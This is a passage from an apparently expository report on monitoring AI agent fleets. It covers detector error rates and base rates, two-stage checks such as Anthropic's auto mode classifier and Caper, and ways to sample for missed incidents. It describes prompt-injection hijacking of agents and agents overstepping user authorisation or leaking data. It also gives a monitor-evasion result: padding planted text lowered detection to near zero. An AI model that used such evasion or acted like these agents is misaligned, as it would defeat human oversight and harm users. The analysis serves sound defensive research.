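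Four of the audited evaluations report false-positive rates. Two of them, which tested the detectors MCPShield and Skynet, used test sets with a far higher share of attacks or anomalies than live traffic. MCPShield uses the content or metadata of tool calls, and attacks made up 86.3% of one of its three test sets. A program that flagged every session in that set would have a precision of 86.3%. Skynet learns only from harmless sessions, and anomalies made up between 16.5% and 59% of its test sets. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless sessions would have a precision of 78% on a test set with 16.5% attacks, but 0.018% on the fleet.

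MCPShield also shows why random splits can mislead. Its AUROC was up to 25.8 points higher (on a 0–100 scale) when training and test sessions could share a task. The traffic classifiers above may have had the same advantage. On AgentDrift, however, holding out tasks made no clear difference, probably because all tasks in a domain use the same tools.

### Unfamiliar tools

An agent fleet gets new tools whenever someone connects a service. To test how new tools affect detectors, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names in the test sessions, so the detectors treated those tools as unknown.

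| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Regression on tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| Sequence model trained with some names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5% to 7% | 5% to 7% |

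Of the first three detectors, the sequence model performs best and the behaviour-only regression worst when every tool is known. The ranking reverses when none are known. The lines cross when about half of the tool calls involve familiar tools, so a company that chose its detector on a test with known tools could end up with the wrong one after a large update.

The cause is inputs that the detector never saw in training. The combined regression counts how often a session used each known tool. If all the tools are new, every count is zero, a case that was absent from training and that the regression happens to score as suspicious. When the researchers held out a whole domain, this multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by between five and seven for every session, harmless or not. Such a uniform increase raises more alarms but doesn't change how the sessions rank. The ranking got worse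 because the weights on the other features had been trained to work together with the tool counts, and they worked less well alone.

The sequence model represented every unknown tool with the same set of numbers, which training had never adjusted. Hiding 20% of the tool names at random during training fixed most of the problem, because it taught the model to handle unknown tools. The model's AUROC still fell when every tool was new, but its false-positive rate hardly changed.

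Even with this remedy, a threshold can still fail in domains the detector was not trained on. Another detector uses a language model to convert the text of each step into numbers, so it can represent tool names that were not in its training data. Its false-positive rate was 0.1% on familiar domains, but rose to between 5% and 11% in three of the five domains when the researchers left them out of training. In the other two, the detection rate fell from 80% to 35% for banking and 62% for email. A team that used one threshold everywhere could therefore get far too many alarms from one group of agents and almost none from another.

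An attacker can also change the scores directly. In AgentDrift, hijacked sessions tend to have shorter tool results, so the detectors learned to associate long results with harmless work. Adding 1,200 characters to the attacker's planted text reduced the combined regression's detection rate from 77% to 3% and the sequence model's from 68% to zero. The researchers did not test whether the longer text would still hijack an agent. In their second benchmark, longer results were slightly more common in hijacked sessions, which suggests that the pattern came from how AgentDrift was produced.

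### Why resetting the threshold is not enough

A team can reset a threshold for a new domain without knowing which sessions are bad, by choosing the score that flags the usual share of recent sessions there. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 sessions. The combined regression's average false-positive rate in new domains fell to between 22% and 31%, not far from its original 19%. But at a 2% attack rate, the sequence model caught only 12% to 27% of attacks after the reset.

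Resetting the threshold controls how many sessions raise an alarm, but it can't change which sessions score highest. If every session in a new domain, good or bad, scores 5 points more than before, raising the threshold by 5 points restores both error rates. But suppose the new tools also change the order, so that half of the harmless sessions score higher than a particular bad one. A threshold that keeps the usual number of alarms will miss the bad session, and one low enough to catch it will also flag half of the harmless sessions, or about 100,000 a day in the fleet.

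After a reset, the fleet's analysts might still get 81 alarms a day even though the detector now missed almost all the bad sessions. As with any threshold set on normal data, they could discover this only by testing the detector on known bad sessions.

Two hundred sessions would also be far too few for the fleet, whose threshold flags only about one session in 2,500.

### A second benchmark

AgentDojo is an older benchmark in which real language models work with email, travel, banking and chat tools while an attacker plants instructions in the tools' results. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 recorded runs in which the attack succeeded and 392 runs with no attack.

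None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift distinguished hijacked AgentDojo runs from harmless ones clearly better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. At its old threshold, the combined regression flagged 22.4% of the harmless runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. The same types of detectors could learn the task when trained on other AgentDojo runs, reaching AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996.

The word-frequency classifier scored 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo, but only 0.52 when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo. On AgentDrift, it had learned traces of the program that generated the data. For instance, the word "2026" occurred in 74% of harmless training sessions but in only 5% of hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attacker's instructions, which real attackers have no reason to reuse, appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked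 runs and in none of the harmless ones.

AlignmentCheck did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo using either language model. It checks whether an action serves the user's request and never reads the planted text, so it can't rely on fixed phrases. But with Llama, it flagged 17.3% of harmless runs and 90% of hijacked ones, for a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless runs and 88% of hijacked ones, for a precision of 32%. Even that version would raise 7,600 false alarms a day on the fleet. It also flagged 31% of the harmless sessions on AgentDrift, so a low false alarm rate on one set of agents may not hold on another.

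The paper lists several limits. AgentDrift is synthetic and comes from a single generator. Its domains share no tools, which makes the test with held-out domains unusually severe. When the researchers held out groups of tasks within AgentDojo, one of the two reversals did not appear consistently. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, tools, attacks and labels, so it is unclear which difference caused the failure to transfer. The researchers also tested transfer in only one direction.

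GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced 81% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs. Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck on this benchmark, which may inflate the monitor's results. All the detectors scored sessions after they had ended, and no attacker adapted to them. Most of the detectors were simple ones built for the study, not the published systems. The findings are therefore better evidence of problems in how people test detectors than of which detectors work best.

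### Catching an agent in time

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures when a detector raises its alarm, because an alarm after the session has ended is too late to prevent damage. The researchers generated 9,429 records of coding agents from 127 patterns of security incidents. In each bad run, they marked the first step at which the agent did something unauthorised. The detectors read the record one step at a time and judged each action before it ran.

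The main results come from 108 bad runs and 108 harmless runs on the same tasks.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Detected runs caught within three steps | False alarms a day in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 17 | 89% | 11,200 |
| 847 pattern rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 1.1 | 23% | 155,600 |
| 23 types of constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.96 | 8% | 50,000 |
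| Pattern rules, with the judge for unclear steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 1.7 | 40% | 88,800 |

The pattern rules caught most of the bad runs, but they were only 1.1 times as likely to raise an alarm in a bad run as in a harmless one, so an analyst could learn almost nothing from an alarm. The combined system did worse than the judge alone because in it the judge reviewed only the steps that the rules could not classify confidently.

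The fifth column is the early intervention rate. If r is the first unauthorised step, the rate for a window of k steps is

early intervention rate = runs first flagged between step r and step r + k / all bad runs flagged at any step

A first alarm before step r doesn't count, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet. The pattern rules' rate was 23%, no better than the 24% expected from an alarm at a random step. Their first alarm came five steps too early on average, on harmless code that happened to match a rule.

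The share of runs flagged within three steps counts only detected runs, so a team should multiply it by the detection rate to get the share of all bad runs caught that early. By that measure, the judge caught about 85% of bad runs, compared with 20% for the pattern rules. The judge was weakest on agents that gave themselves extra permissions, where it flagged 72% of detected runs within three steps, and on agents that sent data out, where it flagged 78%. Data leaving the organisation is one of the most important cases for the fleet.

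A delay of three steps can also be too long. A fraudulent payment takes one step, so an alarm prevents the loss only if it comes before that step runs. The best k depends on how quickly the damage happens.

Felicia and colleagues tested one set of 847 rules, so their results can't establish their claim that all pattern-based monitors are unsuitable for real-time oversight. Their scoring also ignores every flag after the first. This is fair if the first alarm stops the agent, but too strict if an analyst can dismiss an early alarm and still see a later, correct one.

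### How realistic is a bad run in twelve?

Felicia and colleagues calculated that the judge's precision would be 60% at a base rate of 8.1%, the share of bad runs in their larger test set (639 of 7,935). They used the error rates from the 216 balanced runs, and they call the 8.1% base rate realistic and even conservative. At the fleet's base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.017%, or one real alarm in about 5,900.

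The researchers support the 8.1% figure with failure rates from other sources, including 24% in one safety benchmark and 63% to 82% in another. Such benchmarks are designed to provoke failures, so they can't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. But the researchers also say they generated their data partly because genuine incidents in production logs are "too rare for statistical evaluation". If 8.1% were normal, the fleet would have about 16,000 bad sessions a day, and examples would be easy to find.

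AISI's hacking exercise had a similar rate, so 8% may be reasonable for a deliberately risky test. OpenAI's alarm count suggests a far lower rate for everyday coding.

The false-positive rate is also uncertain. The 5.6% figure comes from six false alarms in 108 harmless runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 12%. The harmless runs used the same tasks as the bad ones, all drawn from security incidents, so they may be harder to judge than ordinary work. But the researchers say their generated records are cleaner than real logs, which could make them easier to judge. Even at a tenth of the measured rate, the fleet would have 1,120 false alarms a day.

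### Why ordinary work looks like an attack

The pattern rules had a 77.8% false-positive rate because coding agents, like intruders, install packages, run shell commands, read configuration files and contact remote servers. On a network, an agent's steady stream of automated requests can resemble malware checking in with its operator. Sohail notes that defenders have long treated machine-like regularity as a sign of compromise.

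Canale and Soulis tested their idea of behavioural twins on the processes and connections of one Windows workstation, not on flow records or tool-call records. They ran 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless programs five times each. Three of the harmless programs were exact twins, which ran the same scripts as agents but contacted a non-AI service, such as a package index.

One simple rule flagged any script interpreter that held an encrypted connection to a remote service and had started a command shell. It caught nine of the 12 agents in every run, but it also flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. A broader rule caught ten agents with the same four false alarms. The researchers' own tool, which also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider, detected all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the nine harmless programs.

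The comparison is too small to give a useful false-positive rate, and the researchers changed two of their tool's rules after seeing earlier results on the same programs. It also tested how well the tool finds agents, harmless or not, rather than how well it detects attacks. But the reason for the false alarms also applies to attack detection. An agent that backs up a customer database and one that steals it may open the same files, start the same programs and upload the same number of bytes. To separate them, a detector needs information about where the data went and whether anyone asked for the backup.

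If an agent made a fraudulent payment through the company's usual payment service, the traffic's destination would not reveal the fraud. To detect it, a monitor has to compare the payment with the user's request, as AlignmentCheck does, but a network sensor has no access to that request.

### Are agents easier to predict than people?

Some agents should arguably be easier to monitor than people. An agent that only processes invoices may contact the same few services hundreds of times a day, without the personal browsing and changes of mood that make human traffic irregular. A detector could learn a narrow baseline for such an agent, and one connection to a new service would stand out.

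Some measurements support this. Zhang and colleagues found stable, characteristic patterns of packet counts and volumes in the encrypted traffic of different agents. The four coding agents mentioned earlier made the same number of requests per prompt in every trial. These results show that agents have recognisable traffic patterns, but an agent can be easy to recognise and still vary a lot from one session to the next.

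The session logs of Li and colleagues give a better idea of that variation. The researchers sorted each run's steps into 47 types, such as searching or writing code, and measured how much the mix of types differed between runs. The broad category of work accounted for 35% of the variation and the specific task for another 23%. The remaining 42% was between runs of the same task. Some of this is chance, because the average run had only about 13 steps, and some may arise because one task could include many different questions. A baseline for each task would still leave much of the variation in an agent's behaviour unexplained.

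Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for people doing the same tasks, so there is no direct evidence on whether agents are more predictable than people. It probably depends on the agent. An agent with a single job and a fixed set of tools should be easier to baseline than an employee, but a general coding agent may be harder, since the number of tool calls per session varied widely in *TraceLab*.

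The behavior of many agents can also change at once, because a company can replace the model or tools of 10,000 agents in an afternoon. Employees change their routines at different times, so only a few baselines are outdated at once, and they cause few extra alarms. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* warns that the web-request patterns it measured may shift substantially with new software releases. The sequence model's false-positive rate rose 16-fold when all the tools were unfamiliar. If an update had the same effect on the fleet's detector at point C, false alarms would rise from 80 a day to about 1,300.

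## Following a cheap filter with a closer check

A detector that catches most bad sessions usually flags far more harmless ones than analysts can read. It can still serve as a filter if something slower and more accurate examines the sessions it flags. This closer check might be a language model that reads each flagged session's tool-call record. Running the model on all traffic would cost too much.

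### How the error rates combine

At point D, the example fleet's detector flags about 2,000 harmless sessions and 1.84 bad ones a day. Only about one flagged session in 1,090 is bad, but that is 92 times the fleet's base rate. Suppose the closer check raises an alarm on 90% of the bad sessions it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. The team then gets 1.66 true alarms and 40 false ones a day, for a precision of 4%. Running the detector at point C without the closer check gives 1.4 true alarms and 80 false ones a day.

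A session now raises an alarm only if both stages flag it. If the filter has a detection rate d₁ and a false-positive rate f₁, the check has d₂ and f₂, and their errors are independent, the combined rates are

d = d₁ × d₂ = 0.92 × 0.90 ≈ 0.83

f = f₁ × f₂ = 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

The likelihood ratios multiply too:

odds that an alarm is real = p/(1 − p) × d₁/f₁ × d₂/f₂

For the fleet, the odds are 1/99,999 × 92 × 45, or about 1 to 24. The false-positive rate falls steeply because it is the product of two small rates, while the detection rate falls only a little. But the two stages together can't catch more than the filter does alone, so even a perfect check couldn't recover the 8% of bad sessions that the filter misses.

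### When both stages make the same mistakes

The multiplication is exact, even if the two stages aren't independent, as long as the team measures d₂ and f₂ on sessions that the filter has flagged. The result can be far off if the team measures them on ordinary sessions, because flagged sessions tend to be harder to judge.

Suppose 1% of the fleet's harmless sessions, or 2,000 a day, are hard negatives, such as large but legitimate backups. The filter flags half of them and about 0.5% of the other sessions, which gives the same 2,000 false flags as before. On its own, the check would also flag half of the hard negatives, plus about 1.5% of the others, for the same overall rate of 2%. Both stages flag 500 hard negatives and about 15 other sessions, so the team gets 515 false alarms a day instead of 40, and precision drops to 0.3%.

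A general formula includes the correlation ρ between the two stages' false flags:

f = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

The correlation in the backup example is only 0.17. Even a correlation of 0.01, which few teams would notice, raises the number of false alarms from 40 to 68.

In this arrangement, shared misses raise the combined detection rate instead of lowering it. If the check would miss the same bad sessions as the filter, it dismisses fewer of the ones the filter caught, and the combined rate can be as high as 90% instead of 83%.

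When either of two safeguards can stop an action, the dangerous actions that both miss do harm. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, its classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. This implies that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. If their errors had been independent, about 100 would have gone unblocked. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier also stopped, but only 5% of those it let through, so they would have been a weak backup for it.

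Two stages are especially likely to share errors when they read the same evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 pairs of coding tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same user request and agent command, but in one the command started a tool that also deleted or overwrote a protected file. TS-Guard, a monitor that reads the request, the proposed command and the earlier conversation, blocked 8.8% of the dangerous commands and 8.8% of the harmless ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 1, so as a second stage it would have dismissed most of the real incidents without improving precision.

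Their own system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated container, records what it does, and gives a language model a short report of the effects. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. Caper blocked 84.3% of the dangerous commands and 1.0% of the twins. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins.

Giving the model more text did not make up for the lack of this evidence. When the model read the whole conversation instead of only the command, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 44.1% to 17.6%, but the share of twins it blocked rose from 52.0% to 61.8%. Asking the model to predict the effects from the files reduced harm further, to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

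Caper's developers produced these results themselves and ran each task only once. The 1.0% represents a single twin, so the true rate could be about 5%. No attacker in the test tried to detect the container or delay the damage. Still, the difference between 61.8% and 1.0% is too large to be chance. It suggests that a check that uses the fleet's tool-call records, which can show whether anyone asked for a backup, is less likely to repeat the filter's errors than a better model of the same network flows.

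### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code using a filter followed by a closer check. Claude Code allows read-only tools and edits to files inside the project without consulting the classifier. For other actions, such as shell commands and web fetches, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It first chooses to allow or block the action without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it chooses to block, it reads the same input again and reasons before deciding.

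| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overstepping actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the quick answer | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| After both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overstepping action goes beyond what the user authorised. An example is deleting shared branches of a code project after a vague request to clean up. Dividing the two rows gives the second reading's error rates on the actions that the quick answer flagged. Of these, the second reading confirms 4.7% of the harmless actions, 89% of the overstepping actions and 96% of the data leaks. These rates already include any errors that the two readings share.

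Suppose one action in 1,000 oversteps. Precision after the quick answer is then

0.001 × 0.934 / (0.001 × 0.934 + 0.999 × 0.085) ≈ 1.1%

and after both stages it is

0.001 × 0.83 / (0.001 × 0.83 + 0.999 × 0.004) ≈ 17%

If only one action in 10,000 oversteps, the final precision is about 2%.

The 17% miss rate fits 9 of the 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. This uncertainty matters for safety but hardly changes the precision, which stays between 15% and 18% across the interval. The 6.6% miss rate is harder to understand because it corresponds to 3.4 cases. Three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure, which may be an average over repeated runs or come from a slightly different set of cases. Either way, the evidence that the second reading misses more real overstepping consists of five or six actions.

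Anthropic also doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 tool calls were harmless. The classifier blocked about 40 of them after both stages. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 10 of the 10,000 calls would have overstepped, so some of the 40 blocks may have been correct.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier performed worse on overstepping actions when it was shown the agent's own messages and the tools' outputs. Like Wu and colleagues' results on longer conversations, this suggests that giving a check the right evidence matters more than giving it more text.

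A 0.4% false-positive rate per action also adds up over a session. If the errors are independent, about 10% of harmless sessions with 26 checked actions would have at least one false block. Gusto, a payroll software company, reports a block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the blocks were correct. In the example fleet, blocks in 10% of sessions would affect 20,000 sessions a day, while only two sessions are bad. Claude Code can tolerate this many blocks because a person rarely has to investigate them. The agent is told why it was blocked and tries another approach, so a false block usually leads to just one retry.

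### Later and independent results

The AI safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic's figures from August 2026 show that, on attacks the company had never seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The figures don't include a new false-positive rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop came from more accurate classification and how much from a stricter threshold.

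Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three of its models with the classifier on. But attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the classifier, so the test could tell us little about what the classifier adds. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) responded that he wanted more independent confirmation.

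An independent test from April 2026 was much less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 vague requests, such as asking it to cancel some old computing jobs when other people had similar ones. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions that changed something, and Claude Code allowed 115 of them (81%).

The rules that let some actions skip the classifier act as an additional filter, and they caused many of the misses. In 51 of the 142 cases, the agent edited a file inside the project, so the classifier never checked the action. The classifier blocked 27 of the other 91. The share of unsafe actions caught is therefore 91/142 × 27/91 ≈ 64% × 30% ≈ 19%.

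The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it saw, or 32%, so on this test it was slightly more likely to block a safe action than an unsafe one. Ji and colleagues stress that they designed the requests to be ambiguous, so their miss rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Another language model labeled which actions were safe, and its labels matched a human's on 44 of 50. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since then. But the test shows that a check with a likelihood ratio of about 200 on one kind of work can have a ratio below 1 on another.

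### Setting the two thresholds together

Suppose the fleet's closer check costs $0.05 a session, an investigation costs $25 and a miss costs $50,000. The check still confirms 90% of bad sessions and 2% of harmless ones, and the errors are independent. The table adds a looser filter setting, E, with a detection rate of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. All these figures are assumptions.

| Filter setting | Sessions checked a day | Alarms a day | Bad sessions caught | Daily cost |
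|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 81 | 3 | 63% | $37,100 |
| D | 2,002 | 42 | 83% | $18,300 |
| E | 20,002 | 402 | 88% | $22,800 |
| No filter | 200,000 | 4,002 | 90% | $120,000 |

With the filter at C and no check, the fleet's daily cost is about $32,000. Adding the check without changing the filter raises that cost, because the check saves about $2,000 in investigations but wrongly dismisses true alarms worth $7,000. The check saves money overall only if the team also loosens the filter to D, which sends more bad sessions to the check. Loosening the filter further to E catches slightly more, but it produces about four times as many alarms as the analysts can read.

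If the stages share errors as in the backup example, the number of alarms at D rises from 42 to about 517, and the cost rises to about $30,200. That is hardly better than C alone, and the fleet's four analysts could not read all the alarms. A team should therefore compare pairs of thresholds on the same traffic instead of tuning each stage separately.

Delay limits the choice more than computing time does. At 10 seconds a session, checking the 2,002 sessions flagged at D takes less than six hours of computing a day. But if the check has to finish before an action can run, the agent must wait. The median decision in Wu and colleagues' test took 3.2 seconds, about twice the median pause between actions in Modgil's recordings of coding agents, so checking every action would roughly triple the time between actions. Anthropic's quick answer flags 8.5% of harmless actions. Checking only that share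 would add an average of 0.27 seconds per action.

The filter needs to be much stricter when people do the closer check than when software does. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving company, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. This may work for a few engineers, but in the fleet, sending 10% of sessions to people would produce 20,000 requests a day.

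### Waiting for another signal

An alternative to a closer check is to wait and see whether a suspicious session produces more signals. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2008) calculates how long to wait before acting on a signal from an intrusion detector.

Their optimal policy uses dynamic programming, which accounts for the costs of later decisions when making the current one. Because this policy is hard to apply, they also propose a simpler, short-sighted version. In their simulations, the simpler version did better than acting on the probability of an intrusion alone or after a fixed number of signals (an m-strike policy). *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) reports that adjusting the detector's settings reduced costs significantly compared with adjusting only the waiting time.

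About 1.7% of the fleet's alarms at point C are real, or one in 58. Suppose waiting would reveal 90% of the false alarms as harmless, saving about $22 in investigation costs per alarm. That adds up to about $1,290 for each real incident, so waiting saves money if a real incident does less damage than that during the wait.

If an incident causes $50,000 in damage evenly over four days, the length of the unsanctioned activity in AISI's hacking exercise, the team can wait about two and a half hours. If the same damage occurs evenly over one minute, the team can wait 1.5 seconds, about the time a coding agent takes between two actions. The team has no time to wait if the incident is a fraudulent payment.

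Holding the action while the team or the software decides prevents most of this damage but adds delay. Caper holds back a command's output and turns off network access until the model has decided, since restoring the container can't undo a request that has already left it. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its file changes after a command runs and lets the agent undo them. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% for Caper.

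On a broader benchmark, harm remained in slightly more tasks with YoloFS (21.2%) than with no safeguard (19.7%). Wu and colleagues attribute this to leaks of passwords and keys, which can't be undone, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a more general tradeoff in when to intervene. A monitor that blocks an agent as soon as it writes a risky change will stop many harmless drafts, while one that waits until the agent runs or publishes the change has fewer chances to catch it.

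Claude Code blocks individual actions immediately and also applies an m-strike policy, with a limit of three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If each action had an independent 0.004 chance of being falsely blocked, the chance of falsely blocking three particular actions in a row would be 0.004³, or about 1 in 16 million. But an agent that needs a blocked action for a legitimate task may try several versions of it, so such runs of false blocks are probably much more common.

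### Language models that sort alarms

Security companies now sell language models that act as a closer check on an existing detector, sorting its alarms before an analyst sees them. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* reports on a trial by one vendor, Stellar Cyber. Over 124 days, the company's software evaluated 138,475 alerts from customers, closed 8,047 as false positives and passed on 1,875 as real threats. People agreed with 99.7% of its verdicts.

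The 8,047 closed alerts made up 64% of the verdicts, which implies about 12,600 verdicts, or only 9% of the alerts evaluated. The article doesn't explain what happened to the rest. Agreement of 99.7% leaves about 38 disagreements, and how many threats the software missed depends on the type of disagreement. It missed about 2% of the threats that people recognised if all 38 were real threats it had closed, and none if they were all false alarms it had passed on. The reviewers may also have seen the software's verdict before they gave their own, which would make agreement more likely.

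In the independent tests described earlier, language models judged the actions of AI agents, which is a similar task. The last column of the table applies their results to the 2,000 harmless sessions that the fleet's filter flags each day at point D.

| Check | Test | Bad cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | False alarms left of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 3.8% | 76 |
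| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | StepShield | 95.4% | 5.6% | 112 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31.3% | 626 |
| Claude Code's classifier | Ji and colleagues | 30% | 32% | 638 |

Only the top row, with 76 false alarms, fits within the analysts' budget of 96. The number of false alarms in practice could be higher, because none of these tests used harmless cases that a network filter had already flagged.

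A team can measure the check's false-positive rate on its own fleet within a day, without any known incidents. All but about two of the 2,002 sessions that the filter flags each day are harmless, so the share that the check confirms is almost exactly its false-positive rate. If it confirms 40, the rate is probably between 1.5% and 2.7%. The check's detection rate is harder to measure because the team needs staged incidents that the filter flags.

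## Checking the threshold in operation

Analysts find false alarms by investigating them, but a miss leaves no record until someone notices the damage. At point C, the example fleet's team gets about 81 alarms a day and can count the false ones, but it doesn't see the 0.6 bad sessions a day that raise no alarm. The number of alarms can stay the same while the detector gets worse, as with a threshold reset for new tools, so the team has to measure misses deliberately.

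### Why laboratory results fail in use

The easiest way to estimate how many incidents a detector misses is to use the detection rate from its published tests. Sommer and Paxson gave two reasons to distrust such results in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on machine learning for intrusion detection. First, real traffic varies so much that a threshold chosen on test data may give different detection and false alarm rates in operation. Second, the detector finds unusual activity, but the operator needs to know whether that activity is harmful, a problem they called the "semantic gap".

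In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers from leading security conferences. Every paper made three or more of them, at least in part. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent the real problem, and in 73% the detector learned from information that it wouldn't have in practice. Choosing the threshold on the test data is a related mistake. It makes the published detection rate too high, because a team in the field can't know the best threshold in advance.

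Laboratory attacks can also be too easy to detect. Arp and colleagues examined a 119-minute recording of a small network in which the Mirai malware starts spreading after 74 minutes. Kitsune, a detector built from neural networks, caught 88.2% of the malicious packets at a false-positive rate of 0.001. A simple rule that counted packets in 10-second windows and flagged unusually high or low counts caught 99.6%. The attack dominated the traffic, which is unlikely on a real network, so neither figure reliably indicates how well these methods would detect a quiet attack.

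Later work has added evidence that results transfer badly between datasets. *Evaluation Methodology for Machine-Learning-Based Network Anomaly Detection* (Anjum, 2026) summarises Anjum's test of eight detectors on technical faults (not attacks) that he caused in two software systems. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.96 on his data but only 0.33 to 0.52 on another team's. Three others had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.582, the same as a program that flagged everything. The AUROCs of these three were between 0.17 and 0.22, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

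### Random review

Reading a random sample of the sessions that raised no alarm would rarely turn up a missed incident. The fleet has 0.6 missed incidents a day among nearly 200,000 such sessions, so a sample of 1,000 contains 0.003 on average. A team that read 1,000 sessions every day would find one missed incident in about 11 months, and at 15 minutes a session, it would need 42 analysts.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive how many randomly chosen units a team has to label to estimate a detection rate d with a standard error of w:

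N = d(1 − d) / (w²p)

To get a standard error of five percentage points for the fleet, N would have to be 0.7 × 0.3 / (0.05² × 0.00001), or 8.4 million reviewed sessions, which is 42 days of the fleet's entire traffic. Only 84 of those sessions would be incidents, and reviewing the others would add nothing to the estimate.

### Sampling near the threshold

Misses are more common among sessions that nearly raised an alarm. In the fleet, about 1,920 sessions a day score between the thresholds for C and D, and on average 0.44 of them are bad. That is 1 in 4,400, compared with 1 in 333,000 among all sessions without an alarm. But the analysts can review only about 15 extra sessions a day, so they would find an average of one miss every nearly ten months.

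Software makes this more practical. Suppose the closer check from the previous section, which confirms 90% of bad sessions and 2% of harmless ones, reads a random quarter of the near-threshold sessions. It would pass about 10 sessions a day to the analysts, who would find about three misses in 30 days. To correct for the uneven sampling, the team divides each miss by the probability that the review would find it:

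estimated misses = sum of 1/π

Here π is 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225, so finding three misses gives an estimated total of about 13. Because only three were found, the 95% interval for that total is wide, roughly 3 to 39.

The team also has to sample sessions with low scores. About 198,000 sessions a day score below D's threshold, including an average of 0.16 misses. If the team reads one in 1,000 of these sessions, it will find no misses in more than 99% of months. It will then conclude that the detector catches 1.40 of 1.84 bad sessions, or 76%, when the true rate is 70%. Finding none in a month is also compatible with more than 100 low-scoring misses a day. The method is unbiased on average over many months, but in a typical month the sample contains none of the attacks that the detector is worst at recognizing.

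*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) faced a similar shortage. It sampled up to 25 flagged and 25 unflagged AI agent transcripts from each benchmark to estimate how many violations a scanner caught. The target was 100 confirmed violations, but they were hard to find, so the estimates had wide intervals.

Better sampling designs can reduce the number of labels needed. Marchant and Rubinstein's method updates the sampling probabilities after each batch of labels, and it matched or beat simpler methods in six of seven tests. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends sampling separately from several groups of cases, which gives some protection when the scores are poorly calibrated. But no design based on scores can make an attack easier to find if it gets the same scores as ordinary work.

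### Planted incidents

A planted incident is a harmless imitation of a bad session, such as an upload of fake customer records to a server that the team controls. The team knows when it planted each one, so it can count the ones the detector misses. Suppose it plants five a day for 40 days and the detector finds 140 of the 200. The estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 76%. If the team had planted only 50 and the detector had found 35, the interval would be wider, at about 56% to 81%.

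These intervals hold only if each incident is an independent test. If the 200 incidents were variations on 10 scripts, and the detector caught every variation of seven scripts and none of the other three, the effective sample size would be 10 and the interval would be about 40% to 89%.

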